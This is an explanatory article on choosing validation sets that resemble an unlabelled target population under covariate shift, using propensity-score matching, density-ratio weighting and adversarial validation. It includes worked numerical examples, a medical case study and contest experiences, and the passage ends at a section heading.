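# Choosing a validation set that resembles the target population: propensity-score matching and hyperparameter selection under covariate shift

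## Why ordinary validation can pick the wrong settings for a new population

Hyperparameter selection under covariate shift is a problem when the labelled examples for building a model come from one population, the source, but the model will make predictions for another, the target, which has no labels. For example, a hospital group might have ten years of records with known outcomes from its city clinics and want predictions for its new clinic for retired people. The city records are enough to train a model, but choosing which version of the model to use at the new clinic is harder because the usual comparison measures how well each version does in the city.

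Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x (age, blood pressure, past diagnoses) and predicts a label y (readmitted or not). Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit the labelled examples. Hyperparameters are settings that someone has to fix before training starts, such as regularisation strength and dropout rate. Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameter values, which limits how much the model fits noise, and the strength sets the weight of that penalty. The dropout rate is the fraction of a neural network's units that training switches off at random at each step. Training cannot choose these values, because the model nearly always fits the training examples best with no penalty and no dropout.

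Practitioners hold back some labelled examples, called the validation set. They train one model per setting (a setting together with its trained model is a candidate), measure each candidate's average loss on the validation set, and keep the candidate with the lowest. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by cutting it into several parts, holding out each part in turn while training on the rest, and averaging the results. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single example. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the classical guarantee for leave-one-out cross-validation, which is that its estimate of a model's expected error is almost unbiased. The slight bias arises only because each model trains on one example fewer than the final model will. The guarantee requires future examples to follow the same distribution as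 past ones, and this condition fails when the population changes.

### Covariate shift, target risk and overlap

Populations can differ in many ways, and no method copes with all of them. The methods in this field mostly assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs (statisticians call them covariates) differs between source and target, while the distribution of the label given the input is the same:

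p_source(x) ≠ p_target(x), but p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x).

In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with any given habit. The model's inputs therefore have a new distribution but the same relation to cancer risk.

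Covariate shift is a strong assumption. It fails if some unrecorded trait affects the label and is more common in one population than in the other, because two people with identical records will then face different risks depending on which population they come from. Nobody can test for this directly without labels from the target population.

What one would like to minimise is the target risk, the expected loss of a model on the target population:

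R_target(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from p_target.

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Ordinary validation estimates the source risk, which has the same formula with p_source in place of p_target. Kouw and Loog (2016) point out in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* that a larger validation sample does not help, because the estimate converges to the source risk instead of the target risk.

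A further condition, overlap, decides whether source data can bear on the target at all. It requires that every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source:

p_source(x) > 0 wherever p_target(x) > 0.

If the city clinics never treated anyone over eighty, their records hold no direct evidence of how well a model works for that age group. A later section covers how much overlap is enough.

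### Three groups of patients

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled source patients and 1,000 unlabelled target patients. The two populations differ only in their mix of ages, so within an age group, source and target patients are alike. Training with hyperparameter settings A and B produced two models with the following error rates.

| Age group | Source patients | Target patients | Error of A | Error of B |
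|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 600 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Middle-aged | 300 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Old | 100 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A random validation split has, on average, the same age mix as the source. The error on that mix is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.170 for A and 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.192 for B, so ordinary validation picks A.

On the target mix, A has an error of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.330, while B has an error of 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.248. Choosing A instead of B therefore raises the target error by 0.082. This gap in target performance between the chosen candidate and the best one available is called regret.

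Each age group's error rates in the table are the same in both populations. A is ahead by 0.06 among the young and by 0.02 among the middle-aged, while B is ahead by 0.20 among the old, so which setting is better overall depends on each group's share of the population. Old patients make up a tenth of the source and half of the target. Had one setting been better in all three groups, no change of mix could have reversed the order. For a shift in the inputs to make ordinary validation choose badly, different candidates must therefore do better on different inputs.

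### Why the best setting moves with the inputs

Such trade-offs are common because most models are too simple, or too constrained, to follow the true relation everywhere. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data. The line that fits best across all the data fits poorly on the short stretch where the target inputs lie, while a line fitted only to that stretch fits well there but badly elsewhere. Because a straight line cannot follow the whole curve, the location of the examples determines where it fits well.

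Regularisation strength controls a similar compromise, which Kouw and Loog illustrated with one input and two classes, labelled −1 and +1. They drew the source inputs of each class from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1, centred on −1 for one class and on +1 for the other. Their classifier was a least-squares line, fitted to the labels by minimising squared error plus λ times the square of the slope. This is L2 regularisation, and λ is its strength. They then varied the spread of the target inputs and traced how the squared error on the target changed with λ. The best λ was larger when the target inputs were more widely spread.

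The best λ depends on where the inputs lie because the model is a straight line and the true relation is a curve. For these two source classes, the average label at input x is tanh(x), which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and +1. A fairly steep line follows this curve well when most inputs lie near zero. If many inputs lie far out, that line overshoots badly there, and a shallower line, which a larger λ produces, has lower squared error. The share of correct classifications would not change in this one-dimensional case, because a line through the origin changes sign at the same place whatever its slope.

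Kouw and Loog also measured the effect, using 100 source examples and 100 repetitions. Validation on source data gave a λ that averaged between 3 and 5 for every target. The λ that minimised target error averaged 5 when the target variance equalled the source's, but rose to 102, 207 and 296 when the target variance was 2, 3 and 4.

These figures probably overstate the effect of covariate shift alone. Kouw and Loog describe the targets in this experiment as two classes still centred on −1 and +1 but with a new variance. Spreading the classes also weakens the link between input and label. If the inputs spread by the same amount but the link stayed the same, the best slope would fall from 0.50 on the source to about 0.42 at a target variance of 2 and 0.33 at a variance of 4. With 100 source examples, the fitted slope is close to 100/(200 + λ), so the best λ would be near 40 and 100 respectively.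 These increases in λ are a little over a third of the published ones, but the values are still far above the 3 to 5 that source validation selects.

The same paper includes a test on real heart disease records from four hospitals, in Cleveland, Virginia, Hungary and Switzerland. Each hospital served as the source for each of the others, giving twelve pairings. The λ chosen by source validation averaged between 0 and 5 in every pairing. In seven pairings, the best value for the target was 500, the top of the range that Kouw and Loog searched, so the true optimum may be higher still. In two others, the average best value for the target was below zero with a standard error of more than 250, so there was no clear optimum. These results show that the best settings for source and target can differ greatly in practice. They don't isolate the reason, because, as Kouw and Loog acknowledge, it is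 unknown whether covariate shift holds between these hospitals.

### When one setting serves both populations

An important exception is a correctly specified model, meaning one that can represent the true relation exactly. It does not have to fit some regions less well in order to fit others better, so with ample data its best fit is the same under both distributions.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the proof for models that output a probability for each label, with the loss defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label that actually occurs. At any input x, the expected loss under other parameter values exceeds the expected loss under the true ones by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two label distributions, a measure of difference that is never negative. The true values do at least as well as any others at every x, and therefore on average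 over any distribution of inputs, so they minimise both the source risk and the target risk. Tian traces the analysis to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the result. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The paper proves that for a broad class of correctly specified models, maximum likelihood on the source data alone is minimax optimal for the target, meaning no other procedure's worst-case guarantee is better by more than a constant factor. It also proves that this optimality disappears once the model is misspecified.

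Ge and colleagues argue that the exception matters more and more, because large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct. Storkey leans the same way and treats adjustment for covariate shift mainly as a way to make do with a simpler model. But Ge and colleagues also cite a proof that the unadjusted fit is suboptimal under covariate shift for some very flexible model families, those without a fixed number of parameters.

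The condition "with ample data" matters at least as much as "correctly specified". Hyperparameters such as regularisation strength are needed largely because data are limited, and when data are scarce the best strength can change with the population even if the form of the model is right. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, study this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. Under covariate shift, the best penalty can change in size and even in sign. A negative penalty can help when there are more features than examples, because the fitted coefficients are then already too small on average and a negative penalty undoes some of the shrinkage. In an experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, they removed certain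 digits from the test data but not from the training data. The best penalty was 1.03 with every digit present, 0.48 without the 4s, 0.00 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. An image of a digit nearly determines its label, so removing digits mostly changes the inputs.

Patil and colleagues also find a case in which the best penalty does not depend on the target distribution. If the true coefficients are random and favour no direction among the features, the best penalty is the number of features per example divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) has a similar result for a related model. In these cases, ordinary cross-validation would work well for the target. However, Patil and colleagues do not expect real problems to satisfy the condition on the coefficients, and someone with only source labels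 and target inputs will rarely know whether their problem does.

### The propensity score

Any attempt to make validation resemble the target needs a measure of how typical of the target a given source example is, and the measure has to come from inputs alone. The usual choice is the propensity score. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, introduced it for medical and social research without random assignment, where treated and untreated people tend to differ from the outset. For them the score was the probability that a person receives the treatment, given the person's recorded characteristics. To carry the idea over, one replaces "treated" with "belongs to the target". Pool the source and target inputs, and define

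e(x) = P(target | x),

the probability that an example with input x, drawn from the pool, belongs to the target. Conventions differ on this point. Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, who brought the theory of propensity scores to covariate shift, define the score as the probability of belonging to the source, so their scores are one minus these.

In the three-group example, the scores are simple proportions. The pool holds 800 young patients, of whom 200 come from the target, so their score is 200/800 = 0.25. The score is 300/600 = 0.50 for the middle-aged and 500/600, or about 0.83, for the old. Counting doesn't work with many inputs, some of them continuous, so we estimate the score by training a classifier to distinguish target inputs from source inputs. Rosenbaum and Rubin suggested logistic regression, but any method that outputs probabilities will work.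 The calculation doesn't use outcomes, as Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) stress in a later account of the method. We can therefore estimate the score even though the target labels are missing.

The score has a close relative, the density ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

which measures how much more common input x is in the target than in the source. Bayes' rule links the two. If the pool contains n_source source examples and n_target target examples, then

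e(x) = n_target · p_target(x) / [ n_target · p_target(x) + n_source · p_source(x) ].

Dividing e(x) by 1 − e(x) cancels the denominator and leaves (n_target / n_source) · w(x), and hence

w(x) = [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] · (n_source / n_target).

The two samples in the example are the same size, so the last factor is 1, and the ratios are 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for the young, 1 for the middle-aged and 5 for the old. The factor matters when the sizes differ. With 4,000 target patients of the same age mix, a young patient's score would rise from 0.25 to 800/1,400, about 0.57, although young patients would be no more typical of the target than before. The factor corrects for this, so the ratio would still be 1/3.

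Overlap requires e(x) to be below 1 for every input that occurs in the target. A score of exactly 1 means that the source never includes that kind of patient. Scores of 0 are harmless, because they belong to source examples unlike any in the target, and validation can leave those out.

What makes the score so useful is its balancing property, which Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983. Among examples with the same propensity score, source inputs and target inputs have the same distribution. In symbols, for any value c between 0 and 1,

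p_source(x | e(x) = c) = p_target(x | e(x) = c).

The formula for w(x) implies that, among examples with the same score, x has the same distribution in the source and the target. All inputs with score c share one density ratio, k = [c/(1 − c)] · (n_source/n_target), so p_target(x) = k · p_source(x) for each of them. Summing over these inputs shows that the total probability of a score of c is also k times as large in the target as in the source. The distribution of x given that score is the probability of each x divided by this total, so k cancels.

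Under covariate shift, the label depends on the input in the same way in both populations, so when the inputs have the same distribution, the pairs of input and label do too. Autenrieth and colleagues state this as a formal proposition and conclude that, among examples with the same propensity score, any model has the same expected loss on the source as on the target. Labelled source examples can therefore stand in for unlabelled target examples with the same score.

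With only three age groups, matching on the score helps little because one can compare patients of the same age directly. But with fifty recorded characteristics, hardly any two patients agree on all of them, while many have nearly the same score. Matching balances the inputs across groups of patients, so two individuals with the same score, such as a young smoker and an older non-smoker, may have little else in common. This balance also depends on having the true score, so scores from a poor classifier will balance the inputs only roughly.

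There are four broad ways to address this problem. Matching draws the validation set from source examples whose propensity scores are close to those of target examples. Weighting keeps an ordinary source validation set and multiplies each example's loss by w(x). A third approach judges the candidates by their predictions on unlabeled target inputs. The fourth uses source data without trying to imitate the target, perhaps by holding out whole subpopulations at a time, as Zaveri (2026) did in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*.

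## Matching the validation set to the target with propensity scores

Most source populations contain some examples that resemble those in the target. In the three-group example, the city clinics saw mostly young patients but also 100 old ones. To build a matched validation set, we take some target examples, find a labelled source example with nearly the same propensity score for each, and hold out those source examples. We then train each candidate on the remaining source examples and select the one that performs best on the matched examples.

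Medical and social researchers had matched treated people to similar untreated ones for decades before anyone applied the idea to covariate shift. *A Relevant S-Matching Classifier for the Covariate Shift Machine Learning Problem* (Yatracos, 2014) used matching to choose training data. In the paper's example, Yatracos fitted the model only to the source points whose density ratios fell in the target's range. A matched validation set uses the same similarity but leaves the training method as it is and changes only the data used to choose between candidates.

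### The case for a matched split

Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, describe a version they tried at Uber for models that select which users should receive a promotion. They reason that a model that works well on the validation set should also work well on the target if the two have the same input distribution. Under covariate shift, the balancing property of the propensity score supports this reasoning.

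The method doesn't need target labels, and the lack of them is the main difficulty in this setting. It also requires little change to existing software. Training code usually accepts a list of validation examples, and a matched split changes only which examples are on the list. The loss function stays the same, and features that rely on a validation set, such as early stopping, still work.

Matching also works with any performance measure. Weighting is easy when the measure is an average of per-example losses, but some popular measures are not. The area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends on pairs of examples, and *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) cites it as a measure that does not readily break down into a score for each example. Under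 covariate shift, one has to weight each pair by the product of its two examples' density ratios. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) derives a target AUC from source pairs in this way, with weights that also allow for other kinds of shift.

Calibration raises a similar problem. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often cases turn out positive, so that about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% are positive. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that a calibration loss weighted by density ratios on source data equals the calibration loss on the target. Weighting can therefore handle both measures, but someone has to work out and program the right formula for each, whereas a matched set works with standard code.

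Matching is also less sensitive than weighting to errors in extreme scores. With samples of equal size, a score of 0.98 corresponds to a density ratio of 49 and a score of 0.99 to a ratio of 99, so a classifier that outputs 0.99 instead of 0.98 roughly doubles the example's weight. In matching, the same error might only change which neighbour is nearest. Autenrieth and colleagues give this sensitivity as a reason to group examples by score instead of weighting them, and the same reasoning applies to matching.

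A matched set consists of real patient records, so a doctor can read them and judge whether these patients resemble those at the new clinic. An analyst can also compare the set's average age and blood pressure with the target's. If some target patients have no close match, their records show which kinds of patient the source lacks.

### Estimating the scores

Pan and colleagues first estimate propensity scores with a classifier trained on the pooled inputs. Practitioners call this adversarial validation, a name that also covers using the scores to pick a validation set. The scores should be out-of-fold, meaning each example's score comes from a classifier trained without that example. Otherwise, a flexible classifier can memorise where each example came from and give source examples scores near 0 and target examples scores near 1, even if the two populations are identical. Pan and colleagues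 split the pool into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

The next decision is which traits to include in the classifier. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) defines a prediction error modifier as a trait with which a given model's expected error varies, such as age in the three-group example. A matched set must balance every such trait. A trait that differs between the populations but is unrelated to any candidate's errors can stay unbalanced without harm. A recorded trait that affects the label belongs in the classifier even if the prediction model does not use it.

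It is hard to know in advance which traits matter. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, a review of the field, advises including traits liberally, because leaving out an important one does much more harm than including an irrelevant one. In small samples, however, Stuart would give priority to traits related to the outcome. A trait that almost identifies the population, such as the date of the record, pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 and leaves few close matches. Stuart would drop such a trait only with good reason to believe that it is unrelated to the outcome.

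Specialists disagree about how to judge the classifier. Stuart judges it by whether the matched groups end up balanced, not by how well it tells the populations apart. The limited evidence that Stuart reviews suggests that small errors in the classifier's form, such as a missing squared term, do little damage. Abraham and Hoyos Idrobo (2024), in *Improving Bias Correction Standards by Quantifying its Effects on Treatment Outcomes*, select a classifier automatically by combining its accuracy with the share of scores that are not extreme and the overlap between the two populations' score distributions. For validation, Stuart's criterion seems the better guide, because very high accuracy usually means that the populations barely overlap, which no choice of classifier can fix.

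### Choosing the matches

Matching on every trait at once can fail even with a handful of traits. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical traits.

With propensity scores, the distance between two examples can be the difference between their scores or, as Stuart and others prefer, between the logits of those scores, where logit e = log[e/(1 − e)]. From the formula for the density ratio,

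logit e(x) = log w(x) + log(n_target / n_source).

The last term is the same for every example, so it cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The distance between two logits is therefore the distance between two log density ratios, and the relative sizes of the two samples do not affect it. The same difference in scores is a larger difference in logits when the scores are close to 0 or 1. With equal sample sizes, scores of 0.50 and 0.54 correspond to density ratios of 1 and 1.17, while scores of 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to ratios of 19 and 99. Both pairs of scores differ by 0.04, but their logits differ by 0.16 and 1.65.

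The nearest source example may still be far away. A caliper prevents distant matches by setting the largest distance at which a match counts. A narrower caliper gives closer matches but leaves more target examples unmatched. Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means*, compared 50 widths on simulated data sets of 10,000 people each and recommended 0.2 standard deviations of the logit. When at least some traits were continuous, a width at or near this value gave the smallest mean squared error and removed at least 98% of the bias. The width mattered much less when all the traits were binary. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* repeats the recommendation. However, Austin measured the error in estimated treatment effects, so 0.2 is only a reasonable default for choosing among candidates.

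We must also decide whether a source example can be matched to several target examples. This and the other choices matter in the three-group example, where the logits are −1.10 for young patients, 0 for the middle-aged and 1.61 for the old. A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations is about 0.2 on the logit scale, so it allows matches only within an age group.

| Target patients matched | Caliper | Reuse | Young / middle-aged / old in matched set | Error of A | Error of B |
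|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | No | No | 600 / 300 / 100 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| All 1,000 | Yes | No | 200 / 300 / 100 | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| All 1,000 | Yes | Yes | 200 / 300 / 500 | 0.330 | 0.248 |
| Random 100 | Yes | No | 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.330 | 0.248 |

Matching all 1,000 target patients without a caliper or reuse puts every source patient in the matched set, because there are exactly 1,000 of them. The matched set is then the same as the source population, and validating on it selects setting A. Adding a caliper prevents old target patients from being matched to middle-aged or young source patients, but it leaves 400 of the 500 old target patients unmatched. The matched set then has too few old patients, and the two settings score almost equally.

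Reusing source patients restores the target's age mix. On average, each old source patient appears five times, each middle-aged patient once, and each young patient 0.33 times. These averages are the density ratios, so matching with reuse is close to weighting. The 500 old entries come from at most 100 people, which makes the estimate much less precise than one from 1,000 different patients. Stuart therefore advises tracking how often each patient is matched. Holding out everyone who appears in the validation set would also leave almost no old patients for training.

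For a validation set, it is usually easier to match only a random sample of the target. A sample of 100 target patients has, on average, 20 young, 30 middle-aged and 50 old, and the source has enough of each. If the two models keep the error rates given earlier, A should make an average of 2 + 6 + 25 = 33 mistakes on the matched set and B 3.2 + 6.6 + 15 = 24.8. Their expected error rates are then 0.330 and 0.248, the same as on the target, so validation favors B on average. But a set of 100 is small, and if the two models' mistakes were independent within each age group, A would still have the lower error in about 8% of such sets. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same patients, which makes the comparison more reliable than it would be under independence.

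Taking several matches for each target example gives a larger and therefore less noisy validation set, but Stuart explains that the second and third matches are further away than the nearest one. Extra matches also use up scarce examples faster. In the three-group example, taking two matches for each of the 100 target patients would use all 100 old source patients, and a third match would be impossible without reusing patients or widening the caliper.

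Greedy matching is normally good enough for choosing a validation set. It goes through the target examples one at a time and gives each the nearest source example still available, so early examples get the best partners. Optimal matching minimises the total distance over all pairs. Stuart reports that the two methods select much the same examples and differ mainly in how they pair them. The pairing doesn't affect validation, which uses the matched examples as a group.

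### Checking the balance

Since estimated scores balance the inputs only roughly, Pan and colleagues compare the matched set with the target on each trait, and on the score itself, using the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean_matched − mean_target) / √[ ½ (Var_matched + Var_target) ].

The standardized mean difference (SMD) divides the difference in means by a typical standard deviation, which puts age, blood pressure and income on one scale. Pan and colleagues accept a match if the absolute SMD is below 0.1, and otherwise adjust the caliper and match again. Abraham and Hoyos Idrobo use the same limit, which they attribute to the French health authorities.

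The formula also works for a yes-or-no trait such as being old, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A tenth of source patients and half of target patients are old, so before matching the SMD is (0.1 − 0.5)/√[½ (0.09 + 0.25)] = −0.97. A matched set with 24 young, 30 middle-aged and 46 old patients would pass, since the SMD is about −0.08 for being old and 0.10 for being young, just under the limit. The errors on that set would be 0.314 for A and 0.242 for B. The remaining imbalance reduces B's lead from 0.082 to 0.072, which doesn't change the choice here but could if the two models' errors were closer.

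Other versions of the SMD use a different denominator. Stuart divides by the standard deviation in the full treated group, which corresponds to the full target sample. She uses the same value before and after matching, so any change in the SMD comes only from changes in the means. This version gives −0.80 for old patients before matching. Stuart also reports a looser limit of 0.25, but for studies that later correct the remaining imbalance with regression. Ordinary validation has no such step, so the stricter limit suits it better.

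A small SMD means only that two averages are close. A group of sixty-year-olds has the same mean age as a group split evenly between forty- and eighty-year-olds, but a model could perform very differently on the two. Stuart also recommends checking squares and products of traits, and cites a rule that the propensity score's variance in one group should be between half and twice that in the other. If a trait is out of balance, one can add its square or its interactions to the classifier, re-estimate the scores and match again.

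Significance tests are a poor substitute for the standardized mean difference (SMD). They are less likely to detect a difference in a smaller sample, so discarding matched examples at random can make the balance seem to improve. The SMD doesn't have this problem, but it is noisy when the set is small. Even a random draw of 100 patients from the target would miss the 0.1 limit on about a third of traits, because the standard error of an average over 100 people is a tenth of a standard deviation. With a set that small, a few traits over the limit don't show that the matching went wrong.

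Repeating the match until it balances is legitimate as long as nobody looks at the labels or the candidates' results in the meantime. Stuart makes the same point about medical studies, where researchers might keep the match that gives the answer they want. Abraham and Hoyos Idrobo counted 88 combinations of score model and matching method in MatchIt, a widely used software package, and found that many passed the balance check but gave different estimates of the same treatment effect. Different matched sets could likewise favour different candidates. One safeguard is to settle on the match before scoring any candidate, and another is to check whether several acceptable matches lead to the same candidate.

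### Holding out the matches

Once the balance is acceptable, the matched examples become the validation set and the rest of the source data become the training set. Pan and colleagues suggest a validation set of about 20% of the labelled data. In the three-group example, holding out the matched 100 leaves 580 young, 270 middle-aged and 50 old patients for training. A random split of the same size would have left about 90 old patients. Matching therefore leaves the training set with fewer of the examples that are most useful for the target, a drawback that a later section examines.

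When the source has too few good matches to fill a validation set, Pan and colleagues instead use the labelled examples with the highest propensity scores. This target-like validation set leans towards the target but doesn't reproduce the target's mix of examples. With 100 places to fill, it would contain only the 100 old patients.

### A matched split in a study of prostate cancer

Chan, Alaa and colleagues used a matched validation set in a medical problem of this kind in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2020). They wrote that hyperparameter optimisation "remains an open problem under covariate shift". *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still describes tuning as an often overlooked part of evaluating models under shift.

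Chan and colleagues wanted to predict which prostate cancer patients would die. Their labelled data covered 240,486 patients in SEER, an American cancer registry, and their target was a group of 10,086 British patients. The records included each patient's age, clinical stage, treatment, level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a marker in the blood) and Gleason score, which grades how abnormal the tumour looks. The British patients were older at diagnosis, with an average age of 70 compared with 66 for the Americans. They also had higher PSA levels and Gleason scores, though their cancers were at less advanced stages.

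The paper is mainly about uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a standard way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty, leaves dropout on during prediction. The network runs many times on the same patient with different units switched off, and the spread of its predictions measures the uncertainty. However, the spread can stay narrow for patients unlike any in the training data.

Chan and colleagues' alternative, transductive dropout, uses the unlabelled target inputs to correct this. A second network sets the dropout rate separately for each patient. A new term in the training loss converts the variance v of the model's predictions into a number between 0 and 1, v/(1 + v), and penalises the model when that number poorly predicts whether the patient belongs to the target. Training therefore raises the variance where target patients are common and source patients are rare, and keeps it low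 where source patients are plentiful, so the variance in effect becomes a rough estimate of the propensity score.

On the British patients, transductive dropout had an AUROC of 0.861 for predicting death, against 0.729 for ordinary Monte Carlo dropout. A version without the new loss term reached 0.836, so most of the improvement came from letting the dropout rate vary between patients. Chan and colleagues also tested whether high variance predicted the model's mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.857 with transductive dropout and 0.730 with Monte Carlo dropout.

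They used matching to select the validation set for choosing hyperparameters. This set was 10% of the labelled data, selected "not entirely randomly, but based on propensity score ..." to make it resemble the target more closely. They then ran a grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values, for all the models they compared. A year later, Autenrieth and colleagues cited the paper as their example of using matching to obtain validation data.

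The paper does not state how many matches each British patient received, what caliper the matching used, or whether the matched patients resembled the British ones on any trait. It also does not name the measure that the grid search optimised. That measure could well have affected the choice of settings, since those that best predict death may not give the best uncertainty estimates.

If Chan and colleagues used the whole registry, they can't have built the validation set by one-to-one matching alone. Ten percent of the registry is about 24,000 patients, and one-to-one matching to the British sample can produce at most 10,086. They must have taken several matches for each British patient or filled the set in some other way. The phrase "not entirely randomly" is consistent with a partly random selection.

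Such gaps are common even in studies that depend on matching for their main result. Abraham and Hoyos Idrobo cite reviews of the applied literature in which 17% to 48% of studies failed to check balance adequately and 30% to 48% did not properly report the matching method. Chan and colleagues treated the split as a side issue and did not test whether it helped. They used the same validation set for every model, so comparing the models cannot show whether a random 10% would have led to better or worse settings. They could have found out by repeating the grid search with a random split and scoring the resulting models on the British outcomes, as they did for their final models.

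## What happened when target-like validation sets were tried

Since 2016, competitors in machine-learning contests have compared ordinary validation sets with target-like ones, made up of the labelled examples with the highest propensity scores. Contests suit this comparison because entrants receive labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples, and a leaderboard shows how their models score on the hidden test labels. Entrants can therefore check whether a validation set favoured the model that scored best on the test set.

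### Highest-score selection in contests

The idea first appeared on the machine-learning blog FastML, where *Adversarial validation, part one* proposed adversarial validation as a way to choose a target-like validation set. Pan and colleagues credit the post to Zygmunt Zając and trace the method's name to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The likeness is loose, because adversarial validation does not train its classifier against another model.

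The post's own example was a contest without any shift, the Santander Customer Satisfaction contest on Kaggle. Three classifiers trained to separate the training examples from the test examples did no better than guessing, with AUCs between 49.8% and 50.1%. Ordinary validation gave logistic regression an AUC of 58.3% and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 75.3%. Their final leaderboard scores were 61.5% and 74.4%, so the ordinary split had ranked the two models correctly without a target-like validation set.

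FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two* covered a harder case, a Numerai contest with financial time series data. The classifier reached an AUC of 87% on this data. The post compared logistic regression on scaled inputs with a version that also used polynomial features (squares and pairwise products of the inputs).

| Model | Random validation, AUC | Leaderboard, AUC | Target-like validation, log loss | Final leaderboard, log loss |
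|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.52% | 52.78% | 0.6922 | 0.6916 |
| With polynomial features | 53.62% | 51.78% | 0.6958 | 0.6954 |

Higher is better for AUC and lower is better for log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The polynomial model was slightly ahead in random validation but a full point behind on the leaderboard. FastML then validated on the 5,000 training examples with the highest propensity scores. Plain logistic regression had the lower log loss on that set, as it did on the final leaderboard, and by almost the same margin. The absolute values also agreed. A model that predicts 50% for every example has a log loss of about 0.6931, and the target-like set correctly indicated that the polynomial model would do worse than this on the leaderboard.

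This success is less convincing than it looks, because the performance measure changed along with the validation set. Numerai had switched from AUC to log loss between the two comparisons, and FastML gives no log loss for the random split, so the plain model might have scored better on that measure there too. AUC is available for both splits, and the polynomial model still had the higher AUC on the target-like set, by 52.57% to 52.54%. The ranking by accuracy did reverse, with the polynomial model 0.56 points ahead on the random split and 0.20 points behind on the target-like set, but the second gap amounts to ten predictions out of 5,000.

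Only about 50 training examples had scores above 0.5, so the classifier rated nearly all of the 5,000 as more likely to be training examples than test examples. That figure depends partly on sample sizes, but most of the validation set was probably not very typical of the target. With only two models to compare, choosing at random would have picked the right one half the time.

By 2018 the method was familiar on Kaggle. *Adversarial Validationのメモ* (upura, 2018), a Japanese blog post, recommends it when an entrant's own validation scores disagree with the leaderboard. The post also describes a variant that the second-place team in the Home Credit Default Risk contest used to choose weights for combining several models. The team drew a random sample of training data, using adversarial validation to set each example's chance of selection, found the weights that worked best on that sample, and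 repeated the process until the weights stabilized.

Random sampling avoids filling the validation set with only the most extreme examples, but the sample's mix depends on how the sampling probabilities are set. If each example's probability is proportional to its propensity score, the sample only partly shifts towards the target. In the three-group example, the sample would be 39% young, 39% middle-aged and 22% old, whereas half of the target patients are old. Probabilities proportional to the density ratio would reproduce the target's mix.

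*Adversarial Validation to Select Validation Data for Evaluating Performance* (Ishihara, Goda and Arai, 2021) describes a contest in which a target-like validation set answered a question that other validation data had not. The task was to predict whether a shopper who had put an item in an online cart would buy it. For each test session, entrants could see 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 browsing events after the item went into the cart. Purchases were so rare that predicting "no purchase" for everybody was a strong baseline. The test sessions also came from a later period, and the final stage allowed only ten submissions, too few to use the leaderboard as a validation set.

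On the target-like set, the team's models did better when more browsing events were available. The team therefore predicted purchases only for the few ten-event sessions it was most confident about. These predictions beat the baseline, but the models for shorter sessions did not help. Neither cross-validation nor a random sample of training data as large as the test set had given the team results it could act on. The random sample's failure suggests that the choice of examples mattered, not just their number.

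The team finished third with a score of 3.6303, against 3.6344 for the winner and 3.6301 for fourth place, according to the contest workshop's leaderboard (SIGIR eCom, 2021). A high finish also reflects many decisions besides validation. Validation informed the team's choice of which sessions to make predictions for, which is quite different from choosing a regularisation strength.

### The test of matching at Uber

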